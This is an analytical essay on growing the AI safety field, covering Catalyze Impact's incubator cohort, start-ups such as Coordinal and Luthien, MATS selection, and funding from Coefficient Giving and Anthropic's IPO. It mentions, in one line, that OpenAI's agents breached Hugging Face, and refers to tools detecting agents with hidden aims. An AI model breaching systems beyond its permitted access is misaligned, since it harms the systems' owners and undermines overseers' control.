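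The pair had spent months on grant applications by then. The LTFF rejected one because Coordinal Research had applied as a for-profit. The pair had told the fund two weeks before the rejection that they were becoming a nonprofit, but that was too late for the round, and they had found no public notice of the rule. They later incorporated as a company anyway, partly because grants were so slow.

Coordinal's $125,000 came to $62,500 for each founder, which is within the range of Hobbhahn's smaller starter package, $50,000 to $100,000 per person for six months. Mehta found that it was not enough, because more than half would go on computing and contractors, and the rest could not pay two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. Mehta concluded that grants too small for the work may do more harm than good, since they keep founders trying without letting them succeed. A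 company that automates research has unusually high computing costs, so this is a weaker objection to starter packages for other groups. Still, Hobbhahn's larger package, which covered about a year, looks more realistic.

Coordinal had other problems besides money. Mehta was running the organization, doing the research and building the software, and rarely showed unfinished work to anyone. The large AI companies also kept releasing features that replaced what Coordinal had built. A second partnership, which began in November 2025, ended after about three months. Mehta then spent around $30,000 on computing to improve Coordinal's results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR. The average score tripled in a month, but newer models soon matched or beat that score. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research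 experience.

Hobbhahn argued that people from a failed organization could apply elsewhere with a year's experience. Mehta applied to METR, did not pass the work trial, and took contract work building automation tools. Mehta estimated that the three jobs would have cost nearly $1 million a year at industry rates. Most of that is forgone income, so it does not measure what AI safety lost, but it does mean the founder bore much of the experiment's cost, including about $5,000 a month in savings while waiting for grant decisions.

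Luthien supports Hobbhahn's case better. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, was a former Meta engineer who had also been through MATS. By spring 2025 Luthien had raised about $160,000, including $150,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Its launch depended on this one donor among the many possible members of Catalyze's network. Dhyani's Manifund profile lists further gifts of $25,000 and $125,000 later in 2025.

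Luthien then gained a second founder, Scott Wofford, and changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a social purpose. It wanted to move faster than grants allowed and to release products quickly because the use of AI coding agents was growing fast. Seldon Lab, the incubator it was joining from January to April 2026, also required a for-profit structure. By that summer Dhyani had moved to a new project on cooperation between people and AI systems. In Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, Dhyani wrote that Luthien had motivated much of the new research, which began with about $30,000 of Luthien's leftover money. Separatrix raised about $205,000 on Manifund in 2026.

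This is close to what Hobbhahn predicted. The founder stayed in AI safety, learned something from the failure and used the remaining funds for the next attempt. But donors had to pay for a second start-up, and Separatrix spent its first two months largely on logistics.

A third group, the AI Leadership Collective, changed direction without closing. It had planned a fellowship for 25 employees of leading AI companies, but within a few months its cofounder Cecilia Callas was describing an AI safety communications project that had secured seed funding.

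### Catalyze's next step and the other incubators

In September 2025 Catalyze Impact announced that it would run several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a particular gap in the field. The people it was recruiting to run the programmes and find founders would each be its second or third employee. A small team can run an incubator, but several programmes a year would be a big increase from one pilot that started months late.

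The results of other incubators overlap with Catalyze's. Seldon Lab took Luthien, which closed within months of joining. Def/acc, run by the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, supported TamperSec. Coordinal joined the 5050 programme in September 2025, and Mehta reported that everyone in the programme's AI safety group learned that investors mostly wanted security products and that founders who needed a lot of money had to give up much of their original safety goal. This is one participant's account of one programme, but it matters for Hobbhahn's suggestion that founders could raise venture capital if they were honest with investors, because honesty does not help much if investors want a different organization.

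Halcyon Futures and Constellation also help people start organizations. Halcyon is a funder too, and is among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research programme that has grown to £27 million and made its first 60 grants, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Those grants support research, so they do not show how well Halcyon does as an incubator.

Some start-ups appear in several programmes' records, so adding up the incubators' results would count them more than once, as happens in Hobbhahn's estimate of the talent gap. TamperSec would count for both Catalyze and def/acc, and Luthien for MATS, Catalyze and Seldon Lab.

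### Apollo, Timaeus and Cadenza Labs

Hobbhahn's own Apollo Research, which had eight people in 2023, is the strongest example of a lasting new organization. It has won a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build tools that detect AI agents pursuing hidden aims, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In November 2026, OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They examine agreed parts of OpenAI's work and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

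Apollo also announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Luthien, which studied the change as a model for its own, reported that Apollo had reserved two board seats for independent directors who would protect its mission, and had paid its original nonprofit a fair price for the nonprofit's intellectual property. These safeguards address the worry that investors might pull a safety organization towards products, but it is too early to tell how well they work.

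Apollo is not a typical case because it had a host charity and a startup grant roughly twelve times what Coordinal raised. Its example supports Hobbhahn's claim that the field could use more organizations, but is much weaker support for his claim that small, junior teams could build them with a few hundred thousand dollars.

Hobbhahn's judgement of other people's ideas also has some support. Jesse Hoogland, whose work on singular learning theory he would have funded, went on to cofound Timaeus. By late 2023 Timaeus had an operations chief, Stan van Wingerden, who also sat on Catalyze's board. Hobbhahn's other example was Kaarel, the research lead at Cadenza Labs. Kozaronek cofounded Cadenza and later helped start Catalyze, and Kidd counted his time at Cadenza among the reasons to fund him. Even a small group can therefore train someone to start another organization, an effect Hobbhahn did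 not include in his arithmetic.

### How much the field grew

McAleese counted about 400 people in AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the field grew by about 40% a year. At that rate, it would take almost seven years to grow tenfold, which is slower than any of the three speeds Hobbhahn discussed. At his preferred speed, tenfold every two years, the field would have grown from 400 people to more than 12,000 by 2025.

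Incubators could have supplied only a small part of this growth. The 16 founders in Catalyze's first cohort equal about 1.5% of the field's 1,100 people. If all eleven organizations had survived and each had grown to eight people, Apollo's size at launch, they would have employed 88 people, or 8% of the field. That would be an excellent result for a small pilot. But growing the field by 216% in a year would take almost 2,400 new people, or 27 such cohorts with no failures.

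Established organizations can take on much larger sums. In 2023 Thomas Kwa cited FAR AI as an example of a good organization that could afford to hire only one research engineer. Two years later it secured more than $30 million in funding commitments, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support to Scale Frontier AI* (2026). That is nearly a hundred times the combined early funding of Luthien, Coordinal and Wiser Human. It suggests that FAR AI had lacked money more than the ability to grow, which supports Ben West's case for building up existing groups. But Apollo was a start-up as recently as 2023, so some of the growth at today's established organizations is a delayed result of founding new ones.

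Hobbhahn's simplest benchmark was for at least half of MATS participants to find jobs immediately after the programme. Kidd reports that MATS has now supported 446 researchers, but that figure includes everyone the programme has trained, whether or not they were hired. The benchmark also needs a careful definition of a job. Dhyani, Mehta and Thibodeau, all alumni in Catalyze's pilot, went from MATS into organizations of their own, and it is unclear whether a founder living partly on savings counts as employed.

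## What is scarce now: founders, ideas or grantmakers

In 2023 Hobbhahn and the founders of Catalyze Impact thought that AI safety had too few jobs for the people who wanted them. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was searching publicly for people to start AI safety organizations, using talent scouts and offering a bounty for successful referrals. According to its *About Project Tailwind*, "top talent is the bottleneck to progress".

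The two complaints are compatible, since a field can turn away hundreds of capable junior researchers and still lack the few people who could employ them. But Hobbhahn had expected more people to start groups once a large funder announced fast funding. If the money has arrived and founders are still scarce, something other than a lack of money was holding potential founders back.

### Kidd's case for founders

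In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gave researchers and prolific writers more status, better pay and better access to advisers than people who built organizations, so talented founders went elsewhere. He also thought the people most worried about an AI catastrophe tended to be cautious and drawn to theory, which made them less likely to start companies. Grantmakers, in his view, had worsened the shortage by holding back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. Kidd called much of this "hot takes" and acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he runs the kind of organization he was praising.

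Kidd's figures came from MATS, where applications to mentor were growing 50% a year and applications to take part even faster, but the number of researchers deployed in safety work was growing only 25% a year. At that rate, tenfold growth takes a little over ten years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3). Kidd wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, and thought that training programmes and founders were the main constraints.

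His target requires growth of 33% to 78% a year. The upper figure equals tenfold growth every four years, the middle of Hobbhahn's three speeds. McAleese's counts imply growth of roughly 40% a year, which already exceeds the lower figure. Kidd did not define "deployed" researchers, so his 1.25 may measure something narrower than McAleese's headcounts. Either way, the numbers show that more people want to enter the field than do, but not that a shortage of founders is the reason.

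### Whether more founders would help

A commenter who had judged applications for the LTFF agreed that many more people should found organizations but thought Kidd's arguments for it were weak. The commenter argued that anyone who just wanted a bigger field could join and help recruit for Anthropic, DeepMind or FAR AI's research hub, which could absorb a lot of talent. The commenter thought this would often be bad for the world, but did not expect Kidd to agree. Kidd replied that a great founder would not have more impact there than by starting a research organization or a training programme. He gave no evidence for this, and FAR AI, for one, now has the money to grow quickly.

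The same commenter worried most about feedback. A charity with a poor strategy can carry on for years if its funders like it, whereas a company that makes something useless loses its customers. The charity's founder therefore needs an independent understanding of the problem, which the commenter thought people should demonstrate by writing publicly or by working for a long time under somebody who had it. Without that understanding, young people who set out to found something "in AI safety" would probably end up selling training environments, the simulated tasks that AI companies use to train their models.

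Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas thoroughly but disagreed that they had to publish research or forum posts to do so. He knew of only two such training-data companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted AI safety. The commenter answered that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years.

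Another commenter thought founding was a poor choice for newcomers, because a junior employee can defer to a mentor, while a founder constantly has to make difficult judgements alone and may never learn which were wrong. The commenter struggled to think of an organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced cofounder. This directly challenges Hobbhahn's plan for small junior groups, and nothing in the record of Catalyze's first cohort rebuts it. It applies less to pairing a newcomer who can run a company with a researcher who knows the field, as Catalyze set out to do.

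The dispute over ideas has also changed since 2023. Kidd listed research areas that he thought could absorb more people, such as AI control and the study of models' inner workings. But most of these areas already had organizations, and one commenter replied that the real value of a start-up lies in doing something new. Someone who wants to test models for dangerous behaviour can join METR, so a fifth evaluations company adds little. The commenter feared that incubators, pitch documents and rounds of feedback would steer founders towards such familiar projects.

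Worthwhile projects do not seem hard to name. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's list of gaps included better systems for reporting AI incidents, technology to verify international AI treaties, and tools to detect attempts to steal a model. The funder said it received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done. A capable manager could build an organization around one of these projects without an original theory of alignment. Ideas for making a superhuman AI system safe may still be scarce, and listing more organizations to start would not supply them.

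### Selection at MATS

Kidd said he did not really understand the worry that rapid growth would dilute the field, because programmes could keep their standards high. The commenter with LTFF experience replied that as a place on a programme becomes more valuable, applicants learn what the selectors reward, and those who are rejected press for lower standards or turn hostile. This makes every signal of talent less reliable.

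They used MATS as their test case. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every application stage). Kidd also reported that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had risen consistently, though he had no charts ready. The critic thought the typical participant had plainly become weaker over several cohorts, and that half could not explain by the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd called this claim incorrect.

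The acceptance rate can't show whether applicants have improved, because a surge in applications would lower it whether the new applicants were excellent or had just learned to pass the tests. Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but the critic suspected that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd acknowledged that mentors and their research had moved from theory towards experiments. A participant in both the fourth and the eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped slightly, but also remembered more very weak people in the fourth.

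Both men could be right, but about different abilities. A skilled engineer with little interest in the larger problem can do good work on an established team, which supports Hobbhahn's claim that employers were missing useful people. That engineer is a much worse candidate to found an organization, particularly if charities lack the feedback that would correct a bad strategy.

Kidd's appeal to the "multiplier effects" of founders has a similar weakness, because a founder who recruits many people multiplies mistakes as well as successes. Someone who helped recruit for an AI safety institute between 2018 and 2020 recalled that the clearest effect on any participant was that one left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI, though one anecdote is weak evidence about the average effect.

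### What Coefficient Giving now offers

Open Philanthropy, the funder that Hobbhahn most wanted to persuade, moved towards his proposal in stages. Early in 2025, its *Request for Proposals* made about $40 million available over five months for technical safety research, with more if the applications were good enough. It covered 21 research areas. Applicants had to write only 300 words at first and were promised a response within two weeks. New organizations could apply for seed funding, but they faced "a higher bar" and more checks than other applicants, much as Ajeya Cotra had described in 2023.

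By September 2026, founders could apply through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, its first call aimed at them. The terms in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* are much more generous than the starter package.

| Offer | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's smaller package, five people | $250,000–500,000 | 6 months |
| Hobbhahn's larger package, five people | $500,000–1.5 million | About a year |
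| Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000–2 million | 9–18 months |
| Tailwind, seed | $2 million–20 million | 18–36 months |
| Tailwind, scale | $20 million–200 million or more | Not fixed |

The pre-seed grant is close to what Hobbhahn asked for. Founders can use it to develop an idea and build a team before setting up a legal entity, and Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after a short pitch meeting. Founders can apply for seed money after as little as three months. Even the smallest grant is larger than the $125,000 on which Coordinal's two founders tried to live and do research, and Coefficient Giving encourages competitive salaries.

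But Tailwind favours more experienced people than the junior groups Hobbhahn had in mind, such as those with deep research expertise, experience of auditing or security-critical systems, or a record of founding and scaling organizations. It also invites pitches for new teams inside existing organizations, and recommends that founders first talk to anyone already working on the problem. That is close to Ben West's view that many founders would achieve more as managers elsewhere. A MATS graduate who cannot find a job might qualify, but the call will mostly help that person later, by creating an organization that could hire them.

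### Too few grantmakers

Money now reaches the field much faster than it did when Cotra was assessing technical grants alone. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the team making them tripled in size. Its staff judged that the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same. If they were right, Coefficient Giving had been leaving good proposals unfunded. But the judgement about impact is the funder's own, and the team's growth does not prove that a shortage of grantmakers had limited spending, since an organization that decides to spend more will usually hire as well.

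In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from its main donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. At $300,000 per person, the top of Hobbhahn's range, that would pay more than 3,300 people for a year, three times as many as McAleese counted in 2025. Much of it will go to computing and other costs, but a general shortage of money no longer explains why the field is small.

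The organization said that a new grantmaker would probably grant more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. It had extended its hiring deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hired fewer people than planned.

AI safety's shortage of founders makes its shortage of grantmakers worse, because grantmakers have to do some of the founders' work. Identifying a gap, designing an organization to fill it and persuading somebody to run it takes much longer than assessing an application. Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls to free staff for this work, which left people with their own proposals one fewer place to send them.

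A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not accept the explanation, and named five organizations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that could each absorb another $10 million. The fund relied on temporary evaluators who studied the applicants for a month or two, and the commenter asked why a much larger fund couldn't do the same. A manager at Coefficient Giving replied that some groups with a funding gap were waiting for its staff to assess them, while others wanted money from different donors or could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

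Only the first of those reasons is a shortage of staff. The last is a judgement about what the money could achieve elsewhere, and hiring more grantmakers would not change it. The manager also said that people straight out of university could do the job, but that the organization could hire only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Hobbhahn's complaint about employers in 2023, that they urgently wanted people but could not train enough of them, therefore applies to the funder too.

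### Anthropic's money

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches employees' gifts of stock. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

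These donations will support many causes besides AI safety, including global health and animal welfare. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. But even a small share of that money would be a lot for AI safety to absorb. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If 60 people each granted $100 million a year, they would need almost two years to distribute a tenth of the cofounders' pledge.

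Donors from Anthropic may have a conflict of interest. Critics on the EA Forum expect them to favour technical research that suits the company's approach over campaigns to restrain or stop AI development. The conflict is most serious for a new organization that would audit Anthropic or lobby for laws the company opposes, since its donors' wealth would depend on the company it was meant to constrain. The cofounders' pledges are also not legally binding. Good Ventures is only a partial alternative. As a private foundation it cannot pay for political campaigns, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though Pollard notes that he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it.

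Dependence on AI companies' share prices is a second risk, even if every donor is scrupulous. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. If AI valuations fell, funding for that kind of scrutiny could fall too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one contributor reports that Claude estimated a 10% chance that the leading companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and says they would have guessed higher.

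When FTX's money arrived in 2022, some people left their jobs to start AI safety organizations, then had to compete for much less funding after the exchange collapsed. Founders who receive two or three years of funding at the start are better protected from such a drop than those who depend on yearly renewals.

### Venture capital

Investors could in principle provide money that does not depend on grantmakers. AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argued in 2024 that start-ups would attract capital that charities could not, and that paying customers would give founders quicker feedback than the distant goal of safe AI. It also argued that successful companies would produce wealthy, safety-minded employees who could fund others. AE Studio conceded that what customers want may differ from what makes AI safe, and that the plan needed unusually patient investors.

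Investors do fund some safety founders. Kidd named six recent start-ups with venture backing, including TamperSec from Catalyze's pilot, but he described them as AI security companies. A commenter replied that very few ideas both attract investors and reduce the main risks, so founders who start from what investors like will waste their effort. Mehta's experience in the 5050 programme, where investors mostly wanted security products, is consistent with this. Coefficient Giving will consider public benefit corporations, but warns founders that revenue "won't necessarily track the impact you care about". Venture capital looks useful for protecting chips and testing software, but poorly suited to research that no customer needs yet.

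### Less time, and AI researchers

Hobbhahn wanted rapid growth because he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier. Kidd's eight years, counted from November 2025, also end in 2033. According to Coefficient Giving, by May 2026 many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two.

If they are right, most of the growth Hobbhahn and Kidd wanted would come too late. Two more years of 40% annual growth would take a field of 1,100 people to about 2,200. An organization that used the full length of Tailwind's first two grants, starting in December 2026, would finish its seed period between early 2029 and mid-2031. Founders can move faster than that, but they also need time to hire and train people.

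AI systems that do research also change which people are worth hiring. Hobbhahn suggested that groups without a research agenda replicate other people's experiments, but AI agents are likely to take over such well-defined work first. The budgets of Wiser Human and Coordinal already leaned towards computing. As spending shifts further that way, a safety organization needs fewer junior researchers and relies more on people who can choose the right questions and recognize a misleading result.

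The case for new organizations holds up better than the case for hiring thousands of people. Outside auditors, incident investigators and treaty inspectors need independence and legal access as well as labour, and AI agents supplied by the company under inspection cannot provide independence. A small staff with good AI tools might be enough for many of these jobs. That supports founding more organizations, but doing so may no longer create jobs for most of the applicants Hobbhahn saw employers turn away.

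Slower progress would restore much of his original argument, because there would be time to train people and benefit from their work. But the money to pay them could disappear. Chen agrees with a contributor that a crash in AI companies' value would probably mean that AI systems able to improve themselves were much further away. The same crash could make the donors who were expected to fund AI safety much poorer.
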